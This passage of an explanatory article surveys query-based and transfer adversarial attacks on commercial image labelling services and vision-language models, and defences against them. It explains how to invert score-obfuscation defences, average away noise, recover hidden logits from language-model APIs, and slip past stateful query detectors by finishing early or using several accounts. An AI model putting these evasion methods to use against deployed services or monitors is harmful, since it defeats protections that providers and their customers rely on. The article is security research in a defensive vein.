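The rule for choosing targets also matters here. The K target labels for each photograph were the ones the classifier ranked highest for a second photograph. Because the classifier already ranks these labels highly for the same image, they are probably easier to combine than K labels drawn at random.

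On PASCAL VOC, where the test did draw random pairs, GSBA filled two places on 53% of images with the same budget and query limit. It also succeeded on 53% with the two lowest-scoring labels, and with larger budgets it sometimes did better with those than with random pairs, for example 67% compared with 62%. With 100 images, a difference of that size could be chance, but the lowest-scoring labels may also be easier to combine than one would expect from their scores. In one photograph of a person and a dog, the two lowest were "train" and "aeroplane", which are both large vehicles, while a random pair might be "sofa" and "sheep".

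## What happens when the list of labels is secret or the system answers in words?

The rules for choosing a target label assume that the attacker knows which labels exist. Anyone can look up ImageNet's thousand classes, but companies that sell image labelling often keep their lists secret. In 2017, Ilyas and colleagues wrote that an attacker could not know the possible classes for Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition or Clarifai, and that Google's service had several thousand labels.

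Google's service also returned more labels for some images than for others because, as *LFAA* noted, it left out labels that scored below 50% and never showed more than ten. If "toaster" is missing, its score may be too low, ten other labels may have outranked it, or the service may have no such label. An attacker can often rule out the last possibility by sending a photograph of a toaster.

Because Google's scores don't have to add up to 100%, "dog" can score 91% while "snow" scores 84%. An attacker can therefore raise one label's score without lowering the others, but the original labels may then stay in the list and reveal what the picture shows.

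### Skiers labelled "dog", and a rifle without a gun label

Ilyas and colleagues ran a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision with a photograph of skiers. They arbitrarily chose "dog" as the target, but it was not among the labels the service returned, which included "skiing" and "ski". They therefore used their attack for truncated output, starting from a photograph that the service labeled "dog" and altering it until every pixel value was within 0.1 of the skiers' picture. This limit was twice the one in their ImageNet tests.

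The finished picture looked like the skiers, and the service returned nine labels for it:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Dog | 91% |
| Dog Like Mammal | 87% |
| Snow | 84% |
| Arctic | 70% |
| Winter | 67% |
| Ice | 65% |
| Fun | 60% |
| Freezing | 60% |
| Glacial Landform | 50% |

The skiing labels had gone, but six of the nine still described a cold landscape.

Keeping the label list secret made little difference here, because the attack needs the score of only one label, and the starting photograph supplies that label. The NES estimator also works when the score is not a probability.

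The 2017 version of the paper also describes an untargeted attack, on a photograph of a rifle that the service labelled "weapon" and "firearm", among other things. Replacing "weapon" with "firearm" at the top of the list would achieve nothing, so Ilyas and colleagues lowered the highest score of any label related to guns:

$$F(x) = \max_{j \in G} s_j(x)$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of label $j$, and $G$ is the set of labels similar in meaning to "gun". Suppose "weapon" scores 0.95 and "firearm" 0.93. If the attack lowers the score of "weapon" to 0.80, the loss falls only to 0.93, because "firearm" now has the highest score. To reduce the loss further, the attack has to lower the score of "firearm" too. With a budget of 0.1, the original class disappeared from the output.

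To use this loss, the attacker must decide which labels belong in $G$, including any that first appear partway through the attack. The paper gives no rule for this. If the list of labels were published, the attacker could decide before starting.

Each result is a demonstration on a single picture, so together they show that the attacks can work on a commercial service but give no success rate. Neither version of the paper reports how many queries the attacks took. The only figure is for the skiers, which Juuti's team later estimated took 20,000 queries. The 2018 version leaves out the rifle example.

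### What counts as success

Later papers do report success rates on Google Cloud Vision, but they count different things:

| Attack | Goal | What counts as success | Images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | untargeted | a different label comes first | 100 | 91% |
| S⁴ST, several surrogates | targeted | the target or a near-synonym appears anywhere in the list | 100 for each of five targets | 70% |
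| CFM with the "everywhere" method | targeted | the target or a near-synonym appears anywhere in the list | 100 | 47% |

In the BASES test, Cai and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 12 on a scale from 0 to 255, to match an earlier test of TREMBA. BASES needed an average of 2.9 queries per image, compared with 8 for TREMBA in the earlier test.

The BASES measure can be very easy to meet. For the night-time street in Google's documentation, "Street" scores 0.87 and "Snapshot" and "Town" both score 0.85. A change that lowered "Street" by 0.03 and left the other scores unchanged would count as a success, even though every label would still be correct and the change would fail by the standard of the rifle attack.

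The measure for the targeted attacks is lenient in a different way. If the skiers' photograph had kept "skiing" in first place and gained "dog" in ninth, the attack would have counted as a success under S⁴ST's measure but a failure under BASES's. Comparing the 91% with the 70% therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger.

S⁴ST makes its examples entirely on surrogates. It runs 900 gradient steps and randomly enlarges or shrinks the picture, or blocks of it, before computing each gradient. The perturbation then has to work at many sizes, which makes it less specific to one network. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, compared it with M3D, an attack that trains a separate generator for every target label:

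| Target | Labels also accepted | M3D | S⁴ST, one surrogate | S⁴ST, several surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey owl | owl, screech owl, great grey owl | 23% | 42% | 55% |
| Goose | geese and swans | 39% | 63% | 54% |
| Bulldog | dog, companion dog | 46% | 56% | 88% |
| Parachute | none | 28% | 70% | 80% |
| Street sign | signage | 39% | 54% | 73% |
| Average | | 35% | 57% | 70% |

The highest figure in the table is 88%, for "bulldog", where the answer "dog" counted as a success. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so some of the test photographs may already have shown dogs, and the service would have returned "dog" for those without any attack. "Parachute" had no such advantage and still reached 80%, so lenient matching can't explain most of the result.

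The M3D column also shows that such measurements are unstable. M3D's designers had reported 61% for "bulldog" on the same service, 15 percentage points more than in this rerun. The photographs, the accepted synonyms or the service itself may have changed between the two tests.

*S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the work, replaces "grey owl" and "bulldog" with "hippopotamus" and "cannon" and adds two more services. With several surrogates, the average success rate was 86% on Google Cloud Vision, 93% on Microsoft's Azure and 96% on Baidu. With one surrogate, the rates were 55%, 67% and 87%.

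Liu and colleagues also sent unaltered photographs to Baidu and found none that already met the test. This control is useful, but they ran it only on Baidu, where the accepted label for "hippopotamus" was the Chinese word for the animal. It was most needed on Google, where they also accepted "snout", a label that an unaltered photograph of a dog or a pig might get.

How a service words its labels can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack does. SASD-WS, a rival attack that retrains its surrogate on 1.2 million images, produced "street sign" or an accepted equivalent for 79% of images at Baidu, 39% at Azure and 2% at Google. For the other four targets at Google, it succeeded on 57% to 68% of images. A test with only one target could have made the same attack look excellent or useless.

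### Planting the target everywhere

*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) argues that targeted examples often fail to transfer because networks use different parts of the picture to recognize the target. In one example, an attack on VGG-16 puts the features of a marmoset, a small monkey, into the lower part of a flower crown. ResNet-50 relies on the lower right of the picture to recognize a marmoset and doesn't detect one there.

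Their method tries to put the target into every region:

1. Divide the picture into 16 blocks, four across and four down.
2. Pick nine blocks at random. For each, make a copy of the picture in which everything outside the block is a uniform average colour.
3. Compute the gradient that pushes all nine copies and the full picture towards the target label, and take a step.
4. Repeat for 200 steps, with newly chosen blocks each time.

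Zeng and colleagues checked the explanation by measuring how much of the region a victim network relied on was also important to the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the victim and VGG-16 as the surrogate, the overlap rose from 38% to 65%.

The method can be added to other targeted attacks. On Google Cloud Vision, with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, it raised the success rate of a simple attack called Logit from 6% to 11%. For CFM, which mixes in features from other images during the attack, the rate rose from 26% to 47%. But each step processes ten pictures instead of one, so the improved attacks used about ten times as much computation. A fairer test would have given the original attacks the same amount.

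Google's service was harder to fool than ordinary research models. With the same surrogate, CFM with the "everywhere" method produced the exact target label on 71% of images on average across four ImageNet networks. On Google it succeeded on 47%, even though a near-synonym of the target anywhere in the list counted as a success. The 57% for S⁴ST with one surrogate isn't directly comparable, because that test used five fixed targets, while the examples from Zeng's team include targets as specific as "tench" and "American lobster".

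### When the surrogate lacks the target label

In these tests, the researchers chose an ImageNet class as the target and then decided by hand which of the service's labels meant the same thing. If an attacker instead wants a label that the surrogate was not trained on, they have to substitute the surrogate's nearest class.

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer…?*, find that class by querying the victim model. The attacker sends ordinary, unaltered photographs of each class the surrogate knows to the victim model and records the labels that come back. If $n_i$ is the number of photographs of surrogate class $i$, the results form a table

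$$M_{ij} = \frac{\text{photographs of class } i \text{ that the victim labels } j}{n_i}$$

For a target label $t$, the attacker looks for a surrogate class with a high $M_{it}$, called the proxy class, and runs a targeted attack on the surrogate toward that class.

Suppose the attacker wants the victim to label a picture "spider", and the surrogate's labels are "beetle", "boat" and "fruit". The attacker sends the victim 50 photographs of each. If the victim labels 30 of the beetles "spider" but only one of the boats and none of the fruit, the attacker alters the picture so that the surrogate classifies it as a beetle, and hopes that the victim will label it "spider".

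This works because most classifiers must assign one of their own labels even to an object they were never trained on. These labels are often sensible. In one test, the victim classifiers tended to label trains and boats "large vehicle", and beetles and other insects "spider". The attacker needs only the top label for each photograph and can reuse the table for all later attacks. Building it with 50 photographs for each of ImageNet's thousand classes would take 50,000 queries, but an attacker with one target could try just a few likely classes.

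Inkawhich and colleagues built their tests from 30 broad categories of five ImageNet classes each. They trained surrogates on 15 categories and victims on the other 15. In the easier split, both were trained on some dogs, cats and vehicles, but of different kinds. In the harder split, the surrogates' training data had all the dogs and the victims' had all the cats. A third test used surrogates trained on ImageNet to attack victims trained on Places365, which has photographs of 365 kinds of scene and shares only about ten classes with ImageNet.

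In all three settings, the attacks could reliably reach a variety of target labels, though not every one. One version of the attack raised the surrogate's final score for the proxy class. The other trained small extra classifiers to recognise the proxy class from the surrogate's intermediate layers, then changed the picture until those layers responded as they would to the proxy. The second version generally transferred better, perhaps because the surrogate's exact boundaries between classes have little bearing on a victim with different classes.

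The same table could help when the label list is secret, because each photograph the attacker sends reveals some of the service's labels and the kinds of picture that produce them. The table would also expose poor synonyms. If photographs of dogs, pigs and bears all produce "snout", then "snout" is weak evidence that an attack aimed at "hippopotamus" has succeeded. But the victim classifiers in these experiments returned one label from a fixed list, and a service that leaves out every label below 50% may return nothing useful for an unfamiliar object.

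### When the answer is a sentence

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written instruction and replies in text. It has no fixed list of labels, and its reply usually contains no scores. "A small dog on a sofa" and "a puppy resting on a couch" mean nearly the same thing, so the attacker also needs a way to decide whether an answer's meaning has changed.

Transfer attacks can be used when a system returns no scores because they don't need its feedback to make the example. Liu and colleagues made S⁴ST examples on ImageNet classifiers and sent them to four vision-language models. They asked each model to describe the main objects in one or two sentences and then choose the best match from six options: the original label, the target label and four random ImageNet labels. An attack succeeded if the model chose the target label.

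These are the averages over the five targets used for the labelling services, with 100 images per target:

| Model | One surrogate | Several surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V Flash | 68.2% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37.8% | 69.8% |
| Janus Pro 7B | 59.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.0% | 88.0% |

On unaltered pictures, Qwen3-VL chose the original label 99% of the time and never chose the target. The alterations also changed the descriptions. Given a close-up of a bicycle's disc brake altered towards "parachute", GLM-4V Flash described a person holding the strings of a colourful parachute.

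Offering six options makes the attack easier than asking an open question, because the target only has to seem more likely than five other labels. A model that recognised nothing in a damaged picture would still pick the target about one time in six. Guessing can't account for success rates near 90%, but it could matter for Gemini's 37.8%. The control on unaltered pictures doesn't test for guessing, because the model recognises those pictures. A better control would be a picture altered towards a label that isn't among the options.

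Multiple choice can also hide a partial success. Qwen3-VL described one photograph of a garter snake, altered with "cannon" as the target label, as a large amphibian, probably a frog, in front of a military cannon. It then chose "tailed frog", so the attack counted as a failure. Under the rule for labelling services, it would have counted as a success because the description included a cannon and no snake.

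If a model outputs only text, an attacker has to get feedback from that text. The attack on DeepSeek-OCR did this by measuring the similarity between two transcriptions. An attacker could also show the model two altered pictures and ask which looks more like the target. The answer would be enough for random search, but the model may not detect small differences, or may answer differently when the pictures are in the opposite order.

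The four models date from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the hardest to fool, is one of the oldest, and Google has since released several more generations of Gemini. Liu and colleagues tested none of those, nor any model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so their figures can't be applied to the leading commercial models of 2026. Qwen3-VL is the newest of the four, and the attack fooled it about as often as it fooled GLM-4V Flash.

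## Does hiding or altering the scores protect a classifier?

Query attacks improve an image by comparing the classifier's answers from one query to the next, so a provider can slow them by making the answers less informative. The provider might return fewer scores, add small errors to them, filter each image before classifying it, or look for customers who repeatedly send nearly identical images. Each measure makes the service somewhat worse for honest customers, and attackers have a countermeasure for each.

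### Fewer scores and fewer decimals

Truncating a classifier's output probabilities gives only limited protection. If a service returns only its top label and score, targeted attacks need several times as many queries, but untargeted attacks are hardly hindered. A service that returns only the label is still open to label-only attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* therefore overstates the effect of truncation when it states that a defender can easily stop score-based attacks by truncating the probabilities or adding noise to them. Truncation also deprives honest customers of the lower-ranked labels, which a picture library might want for its index.

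Rounding the scores inconveniences customers less, since few of them need a third decimal. It keeps attackers from seeing their early progress while the top score is close to 1. If scores are rounded to two decimals and all but two classes have negligible probability, the top score shows as 1.00 until the gap between the two classes' logits falls to 5.3.

The attacker can make larger changes to the image, as Square Attack does, until the rounded score moves. The attacker can also submit noisy copies of the image. When the score is near a rounding threshold, the share of copies whose scores round up reveals the missing digits.

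### Hidden scores that callers could bring back

Truncation can fail completely if callers have another way to influence the list. Imagine that the classifier in the earlier top-5 example let callers add a bonus to any label's logit. "Toaster", with a probability of 0.000002, is missing from the list. A bonus of 10 multiplies its weight in the softmax by about 22,000 and lifts it to fourth place, at 0.042, while "tabby" shows 0.68. Their log-probabilities differ by 2.78, so without the bonus "toaster" must be 12.78 behind. For a bonus $B$ on label $i$ and an unaltered label $r$ in the same answer,

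$$z_i - z_r = \log p'_i - \log p'_r - B$$

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that callers could recover scores that commercial language model services hid. A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens. The services returned log-probabilities for only the top few, but they let callers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. OpenAI allowed biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens. By changing which tokens received a bias, a caller could recover the whole list of scores for a prompt.

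Carlini and colleagues used output scores to copy part of a language model, not to make adversarial examples. The last layer of a language model turns a fairly short internal list of numbers into one score per token, so every full list of scores is a combination of a limited number of patterns. Counting the independent patterns gives the length of the internal list, and the patterns give the layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates. They recovered the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the length of the internal list and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost under $2,000.

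They warned the providers they knew were vulnerable and got OpenAI's approval before extracting its weights. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive. An image service has the same problem if it lets callers move labels into the visible list. Clarifai lets callers request scores for named labels, so an attacker there would not need to do the subtraction.

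### Adding noise, and averaging it away

Suppose a service adds random noise of about 0.05 to each score, and the two images in an NES pair differ by 0.005 in their true scores. The noise in the difference is larger than the noise in either score, by a factor of √2, so it is about 0.07 and drowns the signal. If the attacker sends each image $n$ times and averages, the noise in the difference falls to

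$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 0.05}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This equals 0.005 when $n$ is 200. A gradient estimate that took 50 queries would then take 10,000.

An attacker can counter the noise better by querying different pairs than by repeating the same ones. By an extension of the cosine formula for NES, 25 pairs repeated 200 times each give a cosine of about 0.007 with the true gradient of an InceptionV3 image. Using the same 10,000 queries on 5,000 different pairs gives almost 0.010, as good as 25 pairs without noise. Different pairs also work if the provider always adds the same noise to the same image, in which case repeating queries is useless.

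Larger probes need even fewer repeats. If the loss is roughly linear over the larger distance, a probe ten times as large shifts the score by about 0.05, and two repeats are enough.

Noise can also change the answers that honest customers get. Dashtbani and colleagues compared two kinds of noise with their own defence, random logit scaling, which multiplies all the logits by one random number, drawn afresh for each query. These are the success rates of untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries:

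| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | NES | Bandit | Square | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise on the image | 2.1 | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| Noise on the logits | 2.2 | 78.4% | 82.3% | 87.8% | 76.5% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 24.5% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 21.4% |

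Random scaling never changes the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same, but it changes the scores a great deal. For the photograph with logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the unscaled probability of "cat" is 0.844. A multiplier of 0.5 turns it into 0.63, and a multiplier of 5 turns it into 0.99995. An attacker who sees the score rise or fall can't tell whether a change in the image or in the multiplier caused it.

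With the wide range, the multiplier is below 10 less than 1% of the time, so almost every answer comes with a score of nearly 100%, and customers get little more than a label. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 0.027 to 0.045. The network was right 95.5% of the time, so its error would be the same if every score were 100%.

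Square Attack's remaining successes under the wide range took 14 queries on average, compared with 74 without a defence. Most of them must therefore have come from the initial random stripes or the first few squares. The defence disrupts the search but can't stop attacks that succeed at or near the start.

Dashtbani's team also tested an attacker who averages repeated answers. On CIFAR-10, with up to 1,000 steps of Square Attack, averaging ten queries per step raised the success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% against the narrow range, from 36.3% to 42.5% against the wide range, and from 56.8% to 82.7% against light noise on the image.

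But averaging is an inefficient way to counter random scaling, because the multiplier stretches all the gaps between logits by the same factor. In the cat photograph, dog is 2 behind and fox is 3 behind. A multiplier of 5 makes these gaps 10 and 15, and a multiplier of 0.5 makes them 1 and 1.5, but their ratio is always two thirds. An attacker could divide the margin by the spread of all the logits and get a loss that the multiplier doesn't affect, without repeating any queries. This requires only the scaled logits, which the paper's threat model gives the attacker. Rounded probabilities would make it harder, since a large multiplier pushes most of them to zero. The averaging results therefore probably overstate how well random scaling would resist an attacker who knows about it.

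### Scores that are wrong in the same way every time

A provider can instead alter the scores by a fixed rule. Averaging repeated queries then doesn't help the attacker, because the same input always returns the same altered score. The attacker has to work out the rule or find a search method that doesn't depend on it.

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), an early defence of this kind, appeared in 2022. Its linear version divides the margin into intervals and reverses the slope inside each. With intervals of 6 logits, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2, so the attacker's progress looks like a setback. The attacker's obvious response is to raise the displayed margin instead of lowering it. A second version, AAA-sine, makes the displayed margin rise in some places and fall in others as the true margin changes, which defeats an attacker who always moves in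 the same direction.

Two groups published nearly the same attack on the AAA-sine defense in 2026. The attacker lowers the displayed loss until several attempts in a row fail, then raises it until that stops working too, and keeps alternating. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues on CIFAR-10, this raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but also increased the mean number of queries from 115 to 2,946.

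Fu and colleagues, the other group, designed Dashed Line Defense to withstand this tactic. It cuts each interval into narrow strips. In half of the strips the displayed margin moves with the true one, and in the others it moves the opposite way, with a jump at every border. For a true margin $L$ between 0 and τ, the two branches are

$$L_{\text{high}} = h\tau + (1-h)L \qquad L_{\text{low}} = h\tau - hL$$

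In the experiments τ was 6 and $h$ was 0.3, which gives values like these:

| True margin | Displayed margin |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.30 |
| 4.0 | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | 0.66 |

If an attacker lowers the true margin from 4.0 to 3.9 or 3.8, the reported margin rises, so the attacker rejects the change. A change that raises the true margin back to 5.0 looks like an improvement, so the attacker keeps it.

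The defence needs no access to the network's weights, takes almost no time and never changes the label. But it can badly mislead a customer who relies on the scores. With two classes, a true margin of 5.9 corresponds to 99.7% confidence, but the customer would see about 51%.

Fu's team attacked three ImageNet networks using Square Attack with up to 2,500 queries and four rules for accepting changes. These are the shares of images that a WideResNet-50 still classified correctly:

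| Attacker's rule | No defence | AAA-sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Sometimes accept a worse image | 36.4% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| The same, but less often as time goes on | 58.1% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 36.8% | 71.9% |

The paper takes the lowest figure in each column as the defence's worst case, which is 60.9% for Dashed Line and 66.3% and 81.4% for the other two networks. But the rule that produced the 60.9% left even an undefended network with 58.1%. This rule is a poor attack on any network because it accepts so many bad changes that the scores hardly guide it. The result shows that this rule doesn't break the defence, but a better one might.

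An attacker who knows τ and $h$ can undo the change exactly, although Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell which branch a displayed margin comes from. For true margins between 0 and 6, the lower branch produces only values up to 1.8 and the upper branch only values above that. A displayed margin of 0.60 therefore means a true margin of (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0, and one of 4.53 means (4.53 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.9. Larger margins follow the same pattern, shifted by multiples of 6. The defence therefore depends on keeping two constants secret, and an attacker could probably estimate them by fading one image slowly into another and noting where the displayed margin jumps.

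### Pointing the attacker in the wrong direction

The Gradient Confusion Defense of Javeri and colleagues has no single curve to invert, because it calculates a separate alteration for each image. The provider knows the weights and can compute both the true gradient of the margin, $\nabla f$, and roughly how a given change to the scores would alter the gradient an attacker infers, $\nabla \tilde f$. The defence looks for altered probabilities $\tilde p$ that make the two disagree as much as possible:

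$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \langle \nabla f, \nabla \tilde f \rangle \quad \text{such that} \quad \|p - \tilde p\|_1 \le 0.5$$

It then rescales the result to add up to 1 and puts the original top label back in first place if necessary. To save time on ImageNet, it optimises only 20 of the thousand scores.

The cost is about 15% more computing time per query and less truthful scores. Over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the absolute changes to the scores added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.11 for noise on the image. The smallest total was 0.07, so no picture in the test kept its true scores. (The average exceeds the limit of 0.5, probably because of the final adjustments.)

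With up to 1,000 queries, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and from 97.9% to 33.8% on ViT-B/16, the ImageNet transformer. AAA-sine reduced the rate on the transformer further, to 26.7%, but only against an attacker who didn't reverse direction.

The explanation for these results is incomplete. On CIFAR-10, the angle between the true and apparent gradients averaged 25 to 28 degrees during an attack. A step that is 28 degrees off still makes 88% as much progress as a step in the true direction, and NES works with estimates that are 89 degrees off. For random search with very small steps, an angle of 28 degrees means a wrong decision about 16% of the time, which should slow an attack but not stop it. Square Attack takes large steps, so abrupt changes in the altered scores from one image to the next may matter more than the angle. Javeri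 and colleagues say that their measurements don't establish the cause.

The tests against adaptive attackers are also weak evidence. On the transformer, averaging the scores from ten repeated queries gave a success rate of 24.0% and reversing direction gave 30.1%, both below the 33.8% that ordinary Square Attack reached. Averaging could not help, because every repeat returns the same scores, and the reversing tactic was designed for the waves of AAA-sine. An attack designed for this defence might use a surrogate model to predict how the alteration depends on the image, and correct for it.

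### Cleaning the picture before classifying it

Some defences change the input instead of the scores. A purifier is a network trained to turn adversarial examples back into ordinary pictures, and the classifier receives only its output. But an attacker who can only send queries can treat a fixed purifier and the classifier after it as a single classifier, and the usual attacks still apply.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PuriDefense* (a different group from the one behind SimBA), made the cleaning random. They trained a pool of purifiers with different designs, cut each picture into patches and sent each patch to a purifier chosen at random. Every patch passes through only one purifier, so a larger pool doesn't take more time. These are the shares of pictures classified correctly before an attack and after up to 2,500 queries of Square Attack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255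 on ImageNet:

| Defence | CIFAR-10: before | After | ImageNet: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.9% | 76.5% | 5.2% |
| Smoothing the picture | 76.4% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 2.3% |
| One fixed purifier | 86.3% | 2.1% | 67.7% | 5.1% |
| Random noise on the picture | 77.1% | 60.5% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| PuriDefense | 84.1% | 67.8% | 66.7% | 59.1% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 67.3% | 57.5% | 46.8% |

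The fixed purifier was nearly useless, which supports the argument for randomness. But Guo and colleagues' figures show that PuriDefense lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about ten percentage points on both datasets, though they describe its accuracy as comparable to the unprotected network's. On ImageNet, plain noise worked as well as PuriDefense against Square Attack. All five attacks tested were standard ones, and an attacker who averaged over the random choice of purifiers could expect to do better, as with any random defence.

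They also tested PuriDefense on Google Cloud Vision with one photograph of a dog. The Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, had 2,500 queries to find a similar picture for which "dog" was not among the top five labels. Without PuriDefense, it found one that looked almost identical to the original. When the team ran each picture through their own purifiers before sending it to Google, the attack no longer found a picture that differed only subtly from the original. The trial used only one photograph, and the attack itself depends on chance, so the result illustrates the defence but doesn't measure how well it works.

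### Watching for runs of similar queries

A provider can also leave the scores unaltered and try to detect the attack. An attacker sends long runs of nearly identical pictures, which few customers do. Blacklight, a detector from 2022, stores fingerprints of small pieces of each query and flags a new query that shares too many fingerprints with an earlier one. But security cameras also produce nearly identical pictures. In one test, Blacklight mistakenly flagged all 100 sequences of camera stills at the smaller image size and 96 of 100 at the larger.

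The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* adds a second check. It works in two phases:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely with some secret randomness, pick random pieces of the picture and compare them with pieces of earlier queries. Group similar queries into sequences.
2. Once a sequence has at least 15 queries, follow the score of the label that came first for its first picture. Raise an alarm if a statistical test finds that each score depends on the ones before it.

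The second phase relies on the score tending to drift in one direction during an attack, because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. For an ordinary camera feed, the score should only fluctuate. The detector flagged none of the camera sequences, but a camera filming nightfall or an approaching object could still produce a steady drift, and the test used too few feeds to show how often that would happen.

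In the main test, 50 queries from each attack were mixed into about 7,000 harmless pictures. The detector found practically all the attack queries, after an average of about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Its false positive rate was 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight at its recommended settings. The paper defines this rate in two ways, as the share of harmless queries flagged and as the share of flags that were wrong. Under the first definition, a 6% rate would mean 60,000 false alarms a day for a service that receives a million harmless queries daily.

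Attackers can respond by adding noise to each query so that it no longer resembles the others. An attack called OARS first probes the detector to find out how much noise is needed. On 20 ImageNet pictures, it let label-only attacks succeed against Blacklight in 35% to 55% of cases within 50,000 queries. It never succeeded against the first phase of the new detector, because hiding the similarity took so much noise that the answers were no longer useful. That test didn't include the second phase or any attack that reads scores.

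A simpler way to avoid the detector is to finish the attack quickly. Forty-five queries is early in a targeted NES attack, which needs thousands, but Square Attack needed a median of only 11 for untargeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50. Many such attacks would end before the sequence reached the minimum of 15. An attacker with several accounts can also continue after losing some of them, although this helps less if the detector compares queries across all accounts.

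### Attackers who hardly need to query

An attacker with good surrogates avoids most of these defences. Random logit scaling, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion Defense all keep the classifier's top label, so any image that fooled the classifier before still fools it. In untargeted attacks, BASES nearly always fooled ordinary ImageNet networks at the first query. Altered scores would not have prevented those successes, and a detector would have had only one query per image to examine. False scores would hinder BASES only on the few remaining images, where it has to search. Altered scores don't affect label-only attacks either, as Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

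Changing the input could help against attacks that use a surrogate model, because the classifier no longer receives the exact image the attacker made. PuriDefense trained its purifiers on adversarial examples computed on ordinary networks, which is also how a surrogate attack makes them. But the paper tested only query attacks, so how much the purifiers protect against surrogate attacks is unknown.

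Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, is better supported by evidence. It alters the classifier so that fewer small changes to an input produce a wrong label. In the 2026 comparison of targeted transfer attacks, the method with the best average almost never produced the target label on a network trained this way. The 2019 tests on CIFAR-10 showed that the protection is weaker when the attacker's surrogates have had the same training.

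A test with a fixed number of queries can make random noise look like a better defence than it is. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack on ImageNet, a network with random noise added to its input still classified 60.1% of pictures correctly, compared with 46.8% for an adversarially trained network. Adding noise also requires no retraining, but it leaves the underlying network as easy to fool as before. If an attacker makes an adversarial example on a surrogate model, that example only has to work despite the noise once.
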